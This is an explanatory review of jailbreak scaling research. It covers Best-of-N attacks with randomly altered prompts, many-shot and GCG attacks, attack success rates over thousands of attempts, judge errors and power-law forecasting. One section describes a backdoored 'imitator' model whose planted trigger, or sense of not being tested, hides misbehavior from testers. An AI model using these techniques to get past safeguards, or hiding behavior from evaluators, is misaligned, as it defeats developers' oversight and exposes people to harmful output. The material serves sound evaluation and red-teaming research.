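# How attack success against language models grows with queries and compute, and what that implies about finding hidden misbehavior

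## Attempts, success rates and budgets

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make an AI system produce content that its safeguards normally block, such as instructions for building a weapon. Developers train large language models to refuse such requests, and the training usually works, but a person who keeps trying often gets through. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when given ten tries.

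Ten attempts is very few, since anyone with a short script can make ten thousand. We therefore learn little about a model from the fact that someone has jailbroken it. It is more useful to know how much effort the jailbreak took and how quickly the success rate rises with effort. People who test models before release face a further question if a model misbehaves only under rare conditions and otherwise imitates a well-behaved one. They need to know whether finding the misbehavior takes more effort than the model, or whoever built it, needs to keep it hidden.

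### Why the same request can fail and then succeed

A language model first learns to predict text, and it can pick up dangerous knowledge from that text. Developers then train it further, most commonly with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's responses, and training teaches the model to produce more like the ones they rated highly. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual result as a refusal mechanism, where the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they construct attacks that make the model fail and then train it to handle them.

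A model may still hold dangerous knowledge after safety training. The training gives it a tendency to refuse, which can weaken on requests unlike those it was trained on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists some ways to get around these refusals, including writing the request in Morse code or Swahili, or splitting a harmful task into several innocent-looking questions. Many current models resist these particular methods, but new methods keep appearing because developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it.

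Chance also affects whether an attempt succeeds. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For each step, it computes a probability for every possible token, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks something other than the most likely token; at temperature 0 it always picks the most likely one. If the opening of a refusal has a probability of 99% and "Sure" has 1%, about one response in a hundred will begin by agreeing, and the rest of a response tends to be consistent with its beginning.

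Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful prompts to four downloadable models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, testing each prompt under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that starts off the random draws). For 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the verdict changed at least once between refusal, partial answer and full compliance. Most of the instability was in requests whose harm people might disagree about. On the Llama model, 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, while none of the 15 self-harm requests were. Some verdicts changed even at temperature 0, which Larsen attributes to rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistent grading. Still, a test that asks each question once will sometimes record a refusal when another try would have produced at least a partial answer.

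### From responses to a success rate

To measure attack success, researchers need a list of requests that a model ought to refuse and a way to grade the responses. HarmBench supplies both, and many jailbreaking experiments use it. It contains 510 harmful behaviors, 400 in text and 110 that come with an image. The categories include cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, harassment and misinformation. Mazeika and colleagues wrote the behaviors with the usage policies of four AI companies as a guide, and removed or altered requests that many people might make for innocent reasons.

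A judge decides whether each response counts as a success. The judge can be a person, but with thousands of responses to grade it is usually another language model. For most of HarmBench, it is a version of Llama 2 13B that Mazeika and colleagues trained for the job. They count a response as a success if the attacked model carried out the harmful behavior or clearly tried to, so a malicious script with a bug still counts. This standard separates the strength of the model's safeguards from its skill.

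The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of successes, and papers compute it in incompatible ways. HarmBench's ASR is the share of attack prompts that work when the model gives one temperature-0 response to each. Other papers count a request as broken if any of several attempts succeeds. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticize one published comparison in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. In that comparison, an attack that varies the model's sampling settings scored 89%, and GCG, which appends an optimized string of characters to the request, scored 31%. But the first attack's score came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while GCG's came from a single response.

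Such a gap can come partly from how successes are counted. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat with no attack, 50 times each at a high temperature, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of 17 published attacks had scored 88% on that model, though under a different judge. This shows that plain repetition is a strong baseline, but the 83% should not be taken as a measure of danger, because many of the requests were mild (an earlier study found that the model answered 31% of them on the first try).

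ASR@N, the attack success rate at N attempts, is the share of harmful requests in a test set that succeed at least once within N attempts each. An attempt, or target call, is one prompt sent to the tested model and one response received.

### The chance of at least one success

The per-attempt probability, p, is the chance that a single attempt on a given request produces the unwanted behavior. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls it the elicitation probability. The direct way to estimate p is to sample many responses to the same query and calculate the fraction that show the behavior. The paper reports many queries with p above zero but below 1 in 100, including jailbreaks that had appeared to fail.

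One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

N attempts give a 95% chance of seeing the behavior when the probability that they all fail, (1 − p)^N, is 0.05. Solving for N gives N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, and ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so N ≈ 3/p.

If a behavior has a success rate p of 1 in 1,000, a tester needs 2,995 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The rule of three, which estimates the number as 3/p, gives 3,000. A tester who stops at 1,000 attempts, expecting one success by then, has a 37% chance of having seen none. Raising the chance of seeing the behavior from 95% to 99% takes about 4,600 attempts. After 3,000 attempts without a success, a tester can claim with 95% confidence only that p is below about 1 in 1,000. A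 million such requests could still produce up to about a thousand failures, and Jones and colleagues point out that deployed models handle billions of queries a day while evaluation sets contain hundreds or thousands.

The formula describes one request with a fixed p. In adaptive search, where earlier responses decide what the attacker tries next, p changes between attempts. A test set also mixes requests with different values of p, so ASR@N is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^N over all of them and depends on how p is distributed. If 100 requests each have p = 0.01, ASR@1 is 1% and ASR@300 is 95%. If one request always succeeds and the other 99 never do, ASR@N is 1% for every N. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a version of this in their data. Raising the temperature hardly changed the one-attempt success rate over most of the range, but it raised the 49-attempt rate because more prompts went from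 practically no chance of success to a small one.

The chance that a judge wrongly flags at least one response also grows with the number of attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a hundred, then after 300 attempts there is a 95% chance that it has marked a safe model as broken on that request. Real judges can be less accurate than this. Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, gathered 6,642 human labels on responses from four models under attack and found automated judges barely better than chance. In one of their comparisons, best-of-N sampling, which repeats a request in N randomly altered forms, dropped from the most successful attack to the least once they corrected for false alarms. Their sample contains only responses that another automated judge had already flagged, so it leaves out the easy refusals and makes judges look worse than they would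 on ordinary traffic. But the measured success of an attack that stops at the first flagged response depends on how well judges handle such responses. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, dealt with false alarms by reviewing every flagged response by hand.

### What an attempt costs

Attempts are easy to count, and they suit an outsider who can only send prompts, but one attempt can take far more compute than another. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps, instead. Running a model takes roughly 2 × parameters × tokens FLOPs, so a 250-token response from a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 4 trillion. An attack that pastes the request into a ready-made template uses compute only for that response and for the judge. In the paper's set-up, one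 step of GCG also runs the model on 128 candidate strings and computes gradients, which requires access to the model's internals, but it still counts as one attempt because it produces one response.

The idea of measuring attacks by computation comes from classical computer security, where a system's work factor is the computation an adversary needs to break it. FLOPs can be converted into energy, hours of processor time or dollars, but the conversion depends on the hardware and the contract, and a FLOP count leaves out practical limits such as memory bandwidth. Customers of commercial models pay in dollars, and Hughes and colleagues put the cost of a best-of-N run with N = 100 on GPT-4o at $9. A provider can change that price at any time without making the model any harder to break. Dollar figures also leave out obstacles such as account suspensions. Harmful queries kept triggering these,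 which is partly why Schwinn and colleagues left commercial models out of their study.

Attack effort can also be measured in skilled labor. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. The talk concerns universal jailbreaks, which help a user through the many steps of a harmful process. There is no fixed rate for converting these hours into target calls. An expert may spend an afternoon writing a prompt that then works the first time for everyone who copies it. An attacker can also do all the searching on a small local model and send only the finished prompt to the target, which uses a great deal of compute but only one target call. How easy an attack is, or how strong a defense is, can therefore depend on whether effort is measured in labor, compute or target calls.

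### Power laws and log-log plots

Budgets in these experiments vary by factors of thousands, so researchers plot them on logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies the quantity by the same factor, as in 1, 10, 100, 1,000. A log-log plot uses this scale on both axes.

A power law has the form y = a·x^b, so multiplying the budget x by a fixed factor always multiplies y by a fixed factor. Taking logarithms gives log y = log a + b·log x, so a plot of log y against log x is a straight line whose slope is the exponent b. If b = 0.5, multiplying the budget by 100 multiplies y by 10, whether the budget goes from 1 to 100 or from 1,000 to 100,000.

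An attack success rate (ASR) cannot keep growing like this because it cannot exceed 100%. Hughes and colleagues therefore plot −log(ASR), which approaches zero as the ASR approaches 100%, and fit the curve −log(ASR) = a·N^(−b), where N is the number of attempts. If b = 0.3, making ten times as many attempts halves −log(ASR), which is the same as taking the square root of the ASR. An ASR of 25% would rise to 50%, then 71%, then 84% with each tenfold increase in attempts. The fitted curve is a straight line on a log-log plot. For a single request with a fixed success probability p per attempt, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially and bends downward ever more steeply on a log-log plot. Many curves look straight over a short range, so a straight line through two or three powers of ten is weak evidence about the next two.

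### A model with something to hide

Suppose a company has an assistant that checks invoices. It catches the fraudulent ones in every test, but it approves any invoice whose reference number ends in a particular five-digit sequence, because somebody planted that exception during training. Bengio and colleagues describe research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data made a model produce undesired outputs in response to specific prompts. The assistant is an imitator, meaning that it behaves like a well-aligned model except under conditions that it or its maker has singled out. Its trigger is the five-digit sequence, but another imitator's trigger might be its own estimate that nobody is testing it.

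Resending the same invoice doesn't help the tester, because the assistant misbehaves nearly every time with the trigger and practically never without it. The p in the formula is therefore replaced by the hit rate, the share of the tester's attempts that match the trigger and reveal the behavior. A tester who tries reference numbers at random has a hit rate of 1 in 100,000 and needs about 300,000 attempts. Two more digits raise that to 30 million, and adding them takes the person who planted the exception almost no effort.

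Hiding is very easy if testers can only guess blindly, but they may know something about the training data, be able to look inside the model, or notice a slightly odd response and follow it up. Hiding also places demands on the imitator, which must recognize its trigger reliably and do honest work the rest of the time. A trigger so rare that no tester meets it will also seldom come up in ordinary use, unless someone supplies it on purpose.

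## Repeated-sampling experiments and the reported power law

The claim that attack success follows a power law goes back to *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, which Hughes and colleagues released in December 2024. They took 159 requests from HarmBench, leaving out copyright requests and those that come with background text, and sent each one to a model up to 10,000 times. Each attempt made new random changes to the request's spelling and capitalization but left it readable to a person. GPT-4o judged the responses, and the attempts on a request ended at the first response it flagged. People then reviewed the flagged responses and accepted any that gave relevant harmful information, even if it was incomplete. This attacker needs no access to the model's internals and learns nothing from one attempt to the next.

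With 10,000 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When asked once in plain wording, Sonnet complied with only 0.6% of the requests, but 100 attempts were enough to raise that to 41%. Newer models have since replaced all the commercial ones in the study, so these percentages describe the assistants of 2024.

The cost of a run, including grading, grows in proportion to the number of attempts, but the attack success rate grows more slowly. On GPT-4o, the $9 run with 100 attempts per request reached a success rate of 49%, the $87 run reached 74%, and the $866 run reached 89%.

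The attack also worked with images and speech, in runs capped at 7,200 attempts. For images, Hughes and colleagues rendered the request as text in varying fonts, sizes and colors. The ASR ranged from 25% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 88% on Claude 3 Opus, and for every model it was lower with images than with text. For speech, they varied features such as speed, pitch and background noise, and the ASR ranged from 59% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 87% on DiVA, an open-source model.

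The researchers also attacked two models with circuit breaking, a defense that trains a model to produce garbled text when it meets unsafe content. The first was an open model, where the ASR was 52%, against 94% for a similar Llama model without the defense. The second was Cygnet, a commercial system with further undisclosed protections. The standard attack succeeded on only 5% of requests to Cygnet. This rose to 67% after the researchers rewrote the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), which took human work that a count of attempts doesn't include.

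### What the random changes add

For comparison, Hughes and colleagues also sent each unaltered request 500 times. This plain repetition was much less effective than in the Llama 2 experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues. With text, random changes to the requests gave 3.5 times the ASR of plain repetition after 500 attempts on two of the three models compared, and 22 times on the third. With images, plain repetition never succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

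The attack needs attempts that differ, and most of the variation comes from the prompts. Repeating the same text at temperature 0 barely raised the success rate on any model except Gemini 1.5 Pro. With random changes to the text, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the success rate by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how easy it is to overlook this requirement. While testing a different attack, the researchers sent an identical prompt 100 times to a model running at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. Each stored response looked normal, but the hundred attempts were in effect copies of one attempt. The researchers raised the temperature, reran everything, and now recommend checking how many distinct responses a run produces.

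When Hughes and colleagues re-sent successful prompts 100 times at temperature 1, text prompts worked again 30% of the time on average, images 25% and speech 15%. The paper's introduction gives an overall figure of about 20%. They found no significant relationship between the changes that worked and the content of the request. This suggests that most successes came by chance from prompts that usually fail.

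The difficulty of a request is more stable. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by the number of attempts each one took, and the rankings for different models typically had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would mean the same order. The number of attempts for a given request still often varied by several powers of ten across models and runs. Within a single run, the numbers were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about as many requests took 10 to 100 attempts as took 100 to 1,000.

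Adding many-shot jailbreaking to the random changes greatly reduced the number of attempts needed. This technique puts many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests before the actual request. On its own, it broke 6.3% of the requests on Sonnet. Combined with random changes, it reached 74% in a few hundred attempts, while random changes alone had taken 6,000. The paper gives the number as 274 in one place and 218 in another, but only 218 fits the 28-fold reduction it reports.

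### Fitting the curve

Repeating a 10,000-attempt experiment many times would have cost too much, so Hughes and colleagues estimated the average curve with a bootstrap, a method that imitates repeated experiments by resampling the results of one. For each request, the real run gives a sequence of failures that ends in a success if the attack worked. The bootstrap draws from this sequence in random order until it reaches the success. It does this for all 159 requests, and the curve is the average of 100 such simulated runs.

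A request that was first broken on its 1,000th attempt is therefore equally likely to break on any attempt from the 1st to the 1,000th in a simulated run, so it has a 10% chance of breaking by N = 100. A request that was never broken is treated as unbreakable.

The paper then fitted the power law −log(ASR) = a·N^(−b) to the curve, leaving out the first five points. Here a is the fitted value of −log(ASR) for a single attempt, so a high a means the model is hard to break on the first attempt. The fit was good for many models. The table gives the ASR of the six commercial models at three budgets, and the value of b calculated from each pair of neighboring points.

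| Model | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 | b from 100 to 1,000 | b from 1,000 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% | 0.26 | 0.24 |

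For Sonnet and the Gemini models, b hardly changes over a hundredfold range, as a power law requires. GPT-4o mini became easier to break than a power law would predict, and Hughes and colleagues noticed a slight bend of the same kind for GPT-4o. The drop for Claude 3 Opus comes mostly from the grading, as explained below.

The paper calls the exponent consistent for many models, but the values in the table range from 0.24 to 0.49. Halving −log(ASR) takes about 4 times as many attempts at b = 0.49 and about 18 times as many at b = 0.24.

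### Forecasting from a tenth of the attempts

Hughes and colleagues tested the power law's predictions by fitting it to the first 1,000 attempts and extrapolating to 10,000 for text and 7,200 for images and speech. The forecasts missed the measured attack success rate by an average of 4.6 percentage points (4.4 for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for speech).

The forecasts were consistently too low for models that ended with a high attack success rate. One reason is that the bootstrap gives a request that fails 1,000 times no chance of ever succeeding, although it might succeed on attempt 3,000.

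Hughes and colleagues instead gave each request for which every attempt had failed a small success probability, drawn at random from a range below the lowest probability they had observed. With text, this cut the error from 5.0 to 3.3 points on GPT-4o and from 3.3 to 0.9 on Sonnet. But with images, the new forecasts were 32 points too high for Sonnet and 26 points too high for Gemini 1.5 Pro. After 1,000 failures, a request's success probability is probably below 0.3%, but it could be 0.1% or one in a million. The forecast depends on a guess about such requests, which made up 70% of the text set on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

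### A worked example

Two points are enough to determine a and b. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ASR was 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000. In natural logarithms, −ln 0.41 = 0.892 and −ln 0.78 = 0.248. While N grew by a factor of 100, −ln(ASR) shrank by a factor of 3.59, so

b = ln 3.59 / ln 100 ≈ 0.2775, or about 0.28

a = 0.892 × 100^0.2775 ≈ 3.2

With these values, the formula gives an ASR of 62.5% at 1,000 attempts. The measured value was 62.7%.

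Solving the formula for N gives N = (a / −ln ASR)^(1/b). Reaching an ASR of 90% would take roughly 220,000 attempts per request, and reaching 99% would take roughly a billion. At the paper's prices, the first run would cost about $30,000 and the second about $140 million.

This extrapolation illustrates how slowly such a curve approaches 100%. It shouldn't be read as a forecast, because reaching 90% would take 22 times as many attempts as the longest run, and reaching 99% about 100,000 times as many. Small errors in b have large effects at that distance. If the line still passes through 78% at 10,000 attempts, b = 0.25 puts 99% at 3.7 billion attempts, while b = 0.30 puts it at 440 million. The test set also has only 159 requests, so at 99% at most one remains unbroken. The last stretch of the curve therefore depends on how hard one or two particular requests are, which is hard to predict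 from the average behavior of the other 157.

### How judge errors distort the curve at large N

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows that if a judge's errors are independent, false alarms accumulate over repeated attempts by the same formula as real successes. One therefore cannot tell from a curve's shape whether it contains real successes or false alarms.

Suppose a model never complies with a harmful request, but the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000. The measured ASR would be about 1% at 100 attempts, 10% at 1,000 and 63% at 10,000. A judge accurate enough for a short test can therefore make a safe model appear highly vulnerable in a long one.

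Actual judges can be far less accurate than that. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) used two automatic judges to grade the same responses from a small open-weight model. One judge flagged 4.4% of the responses and the other 0.3%. In a blind human check of 500 responses, only 14% of those flagged by the first judge were harmful, against 79% of those flagged by the second. The first judge therefore wrongly flagged nearly 4% of all responses. The check also found harm in 3% of the responses that both judges had passed, so the judges also missed some successful attacks.

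Human review removes false successes, but it can also lead to an undercount of real ones. In the experiments by Hughes and colleagues, the run on a request stopped at the first flagged response. If a reviewer later overruled the flag, the request counted as unbroken even though its remaining attempts were never made. This is why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 level off at large N, which wrongly suggests that the attack had reached a limit. To make such early stops rarer, the researchers had the software ignore flagged responses that were very short, mostly repeated the request, or tried to decode its odd spelling.

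Another remedy is to grade each response several times. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting a success only if the judge flags the response every time. If a judge flags a certain harmless response 10% of the time at random, requiring three flags in a row cuts the false alarms on it to 0.1%. The method doesn't help with the common case of mistakes that a judge makes every time. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, different judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a request and still contradicted the human labels. That paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per request before calling the request broken, which would have prevented some of the early stops in Hughes and colleagues' experiments.

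### Replications on other models

The NeurIPS 2025 version of the paper by Hughes and colleagues adds reasoning models such as o1, which work through a problem before answering, to the systems the attack can break. In an online discussion of the results, they reported an ASR of 69.2% for the smaller o1-mini after 3,000 attempts, compared with nearly 90% for GPT-4o mini. The extra training seems to have helped, but the attack still succeeded on most requests.

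*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest replication on a newer commercial model. It used 159 HarmBench requests and the same kind of random changes to the text. With 1,000 attempts per request, the attack success rate on GPT-4.1 mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025, was 92.6% with one automatic judge and 88.6% with another. The older GPT-4o mini had reached 85% with the same number of attempts. The newer model was therefore probably no harder to break, although the 85% had passed human review and the newer figures rest on automatic judges. On Llama 3.1 8B, the result ranged from 88.0% to 97.6% depending only on the judge.

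Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack on open-weight models with no added defense, using 100 requests and up to 100 attempts per request. They measured an attack success rate of 89% on Llama 3.1 8B, 92% on Qwen2.5 7B and 62% on Gemma 2 9B. Different research groups have therefore found that repeated attempts with random changes succeed on most requests for many models.

There is less agreement about the power law. Feng and colleagues support it for large N. They note that when the attack success rate (ASR) is close to 100%, −log(ASR) nearly equals the share of requests still unbroken, so the fit implies that this share follows a power law in N. They also note that the slope varies with the attack, the model and the judge, and is unknown until measured.

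Biroli argues that no fixed exponent exists, based on 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests with two Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. Most attempts added random noise to the model's numerical representation of the prompt instead of misspelling it. The exponent for the share of requests still unbroken started near 0.1 and rose above 2 within the first thousand attempts, without leveling off. A power law fitted to the first 100 attempts misjudged that share at larger budgets by a factor of 1.4 to 20, depending on the model and the judge.

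The exponent drifted much less for the larger models in the table. By Biroli's method, it rises from 0.20 between 100 and 1,000 attempts to 0.23 between 1,000 and 10,000 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 0.38 to 0.47 for GPT-4o mini. Biroli had set the noise so that 1% to 5% of attempts succeeded, and most requests succeeded quickly, whereas a fifth of the requests to Sonnet still had not succeeded after 10,000 attempts. The power law may therefore describe the middle of the curve well but fail once few unsuccessful requests remain. A rising exponent would also help explain why the forecasts from 1,000 attempts tended to be too low.

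None of these replications covers a frontier model of 2026. Biroli excluded such models, citing the computing cost and terms of service that forbid the experiment. The results mostly concern a model's own refusals, since Hughes and colleagues switched off Gemini's optional safety filter and Zhang and colleagues ran this comparison without defenses.

Added defenses could change either a or b. Doubling a multiplies the attempts needed for any given ASR by 2^(1/b), which is about 12 for Sonnet. Halving b while a stays the same squares the number of attempts, so reaching 90% ASR on Sonnet would take 48 billion instead of 220,000. In the online discussion, Hughes and colleagues said that circuit breaking had changed the slope a little, and that they expected classifiers screening prompts and responses to change it significantly.

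## Mathematical explanations of the curve

The power law that Hughes and colleagues fitted looks odd because the chance that a single request remains unbroken shrinks exponentially with repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N. At p = 0.01, that chance falls from 37% after 100 attempts to 0.004% after 1,000. Over the same range, the share of requests still unbroken on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell only from 59% to 37%.

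Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found that every request and every problem followed an exponential curve when plotted separately, and that the power law appeared only in the average. They reused data on 159 requests from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, which several of them had also worked on, and added data on 128 mathematics problems. They included the mathematics problems because *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown and colleagues, 2024) had found the same kind of power law when a model gets repeated tries at a problem.

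### Why the hardest requests set the slope

Suppose p is the chance that a single attempt breaks a given request, and that half as many requests in a test set have p below 1 in 1,000 as below 1 in 100, a quarter as many have p below 1 in 10,000, and so on. After 1,000 attempts on each request, nearly every request with p well above 1 in 1,000 has broken, and nearly every request with p well below it has not. After 10,000 attempts, the threshold is 1 in 10,000, and about half as many requests remain unbroken. The chance that any one request remains unbroken falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the fraction of the whole set that remains unbroken only halves with each tenfold increase, which is a power law with an exponent of 0.3.

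The general argument uses a density f(p), which describes how thickly the requests cluster around each value of p. The unbroken share is the average of (1 − p)^N over that density:

1 − ASR@N = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp

For small p, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np). This factor is near 1 when p is far below 1/N and near 0 when p is far above it, so only requests with p around 1/N or lower still contribute. What matters at large N is therefore the shape of f(p) close to zero. If f(p) ≈ C·p^(b−1) there, substituting u = Np turns the integral into

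1 − ASR@N ≈ C·Γ(b)·N^(−b)

Here Γ is the gamma function, and Γ(b) is constant for fixed b. Near an ASR of 100%, −log(ASR) follows the same power law.

Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse. If the average follows a power law with exponent b at large N, and the density is reasonably smooth near zero, then the density must scale as p^(b−1) there. For b below 1, as in all the fits for commercial models, the density rises without limit as p approaches zero, so the set contains many requests that almost never succeed.

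The simplest example is a set in which p is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The density is then flat, so b = 1, and the integral works out exactly:

1 − ASR@N = 1/(N + 1)

The share of requests still unbroken is 10% after 9 attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. At 99 attempts, 95% of the unbroken requests have a per-attempt success probability p below 0.03. A request with p = 0.5 has about one chance in 10^30 of remaining unbroken that long, so such requests add almost nothing to the unbroken share.

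Removing the hardest 1% of requests from the set leaves p running from 0.01 to 1. Every remaining request then has at least a 1% chance of being broken per attempt, so the unbroken share is at most 0.99^N and falls exponentially instead of as a power law. After 999 attempts it is about 4 in 100 million, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the full set.

On Llama 3 8B, −log(ASR) fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this exception in the jailbreaking data to the absence of a tail of nearly unbreakable requests, since the attack broke every request within its budget. The curve that Hughes and colleagues published for Llama 3 levels off instead, after human reviewers overruled some of the flags, so the exception may depend on the grading.

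The tail is also the hardest part of the distribution to measure. A tester cannot tell how small p is for a request that never succeeded, but can count such requests. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore fit a whole distribution to the success counts, choosing one that puts the right share of requests below the limit of measurement, and calculate the exponent from it. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method had about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a straight line to the log-log plot, and it needed 100 to 10,000 times less sampling for the same accuracy. This shows how well the method works on data constructed to follow a power law. The true exponent is unknown for the real jailbreaking data, so they could only compare the two estimates with each other, and these agreed less closely than on the mathematics problems.

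Schaeffer and colleagues offer two guesses about why requests would follow p^(b−1). One is that people who build benchmarks aim for a spread of difficulty. The other is that researchers are more likely to write about a curve when it is a straight line. If either guess is right, part of the regularity comes from how people build benchmarks or choose which results to report.

### Forecasting with a Beta distribution

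Feng and colleagues turned this theory into a forecasting method called SABER, short for scaling-aware best-of-N estimation of risk. They assume that the per-attempt probabilities follow a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

p^(α−1)·(1 − p)^(β−1)

The parameter α controls how thickly requests crowd near p = 0, so it does the job of b in the previous argument, while β controls the other end. Averaging (1 − p)^N over this density gives, for large N,

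ASR@N ≈ 1 − C·N^(−α), with C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)

A larger α means that success grows faster. (Feng and colleagues state the reverse at one point, but their own formula contradicts it.)

To estimate α and β, a tester sends each request n times, counts the successes, and finds the values that make those counts most likely. A request with no successes in 100 attempts then counts as evidence of a low p, without being treated as unbreakable. The version of SABER that performed best also uses the success rate already measured at n attempts. Dividing the formula at N by the formula at n removes C:

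ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)·(n/N)^α

Suppose 60% of requests break within 100 attempts and the fitted α is 0.4. At 1,000 attempts, the share of requests still unbroken should be 0.40 × 0.1^0.4 ≈ 0.16, so the forecast ASR is about 84%. The paper's baseline instead treats each request's observed success rate as its true p. It assigns p = 0 to requests with no successes, so its forecast stays at about 60%.

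The same formula gives the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen success rate, but a small error in α can change that number greatly. With the numbers above, reaching 99% takes about 1 million attempts per request. If α is 0.3 instead of 0.4, it takes 22 million.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 12 configurations, covering every combination of three attacks, two target models and two automatic judges. The attacks were best-of-N's random text changes; ADV-LLM, a model that writes adversarial endings for prompts; and Jailbreak-R1, a reasoning model that rewrites the request. For each configuration, they collected 10,000 attempts per request and used a random sample of 100 to forecast the ASR at 1,000 attempts. The forecasts missed by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. The largest miss was 6 points, for random text changes on GPT-4.1 mini,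 where the method predicted 83% and the measured ASR was 89%.

Those numbers make the method look somewhat better than it is. The baseline cannot predict when a request will break for the first time, and such first breaks account for most of the change between 100 and 1,000 attempts. The true ASR was above 98% in five of the 12 configurations, which left little room for the forecasts to miss. The forecasts also extend to only ten times as many attempts as the data covers. Still, an average error below 2 percentage points from 100 attempts is accurate enough to replace many 1,000-attempt runs.

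The Beta distribution passed statistical checks of fit in nine of the 12 configurations, was marginal in one, and failed in two. Some of the poor fits had too many requests that nearly always or nearly never succeeded, which suggests two populations instead of one smooth spread. A pass is weak evidence of a good fit, because checks on 159 requests can miss substantial deviations, especially in the tail. A tenfold forecast can still be accurate when the shape is wrong, as in the two failing configurations, where the errors were 0.5 and 2.3 points.

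A few requests may also be impossible to break with a given attack, for instance because a filter always catches them. Feng and colleagues extend the model by setting p = 0 for a fraction π of the requests. The ASR then levels off at 1 − π however long the attacker continues. If three of 159 requests are unbreakable, the ASR cannot reach 99% on any budget.

According to the theory, a tester with a fixed budget is better off trying more requests than making more attempts at each. In a simulation with 10,000 total attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. More requests help because the exponent α describes how difficulty varies between requests, and a small set contains few of the hardest ones.

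### When every request has some chance of breaking

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, studied what happens when an attack removes the tail near zero. Their formula for the unbroken share at large N is

1 − ASR@N ≈ C·N^(−ν)·e^(−μN)

The power-law factor N^(−ν) comes from the spread of difficulty, as before. The exponential factor depends on the safest request. If some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, then μ = 0 and only the power law remains. If the safest request has a per-attempt attack success probability of at least p₀, then μ = −ln(1 − p₀), which is close to p₀ when p₀ is small.

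The formula follows from the earlier integral if the density starts at p₀ instead of 0. Every request's chance of resisting all N attempts then contains the factor (1 − p₀)^N = e^(−μN), and averaging over the success rates above p₀ gives the power law. With p₀ = 1 in 1,000, the exponential factor is 0.90 after 100 attempts, 0.37 after 1,000 and 0.00005 after 10,000. Someone who stopped at 100 attempts would see what looks like an ordinary power law, even though the curve later falls exponentially.

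Halder and colleagues sampled repeatedly from Llama and OLMo models, with Mistral 7B as the judge. They sent harmful requests either plain or with text produced by one of two automated attacks, GCG and AutoDAN. The plain requests gave slow, power-law growth, while adding the attack text could produce the exponential kind. On Llama 3.2 3B, they also compared how the chance of a safe response was distributed over requests with and without the GCG text. In that distribution, the text shifted the edge that governs behavior at large N. The result also depended on the target, since the curve for a stronger commercial model, listed as GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed roughly straight on the log-log plot under attack.

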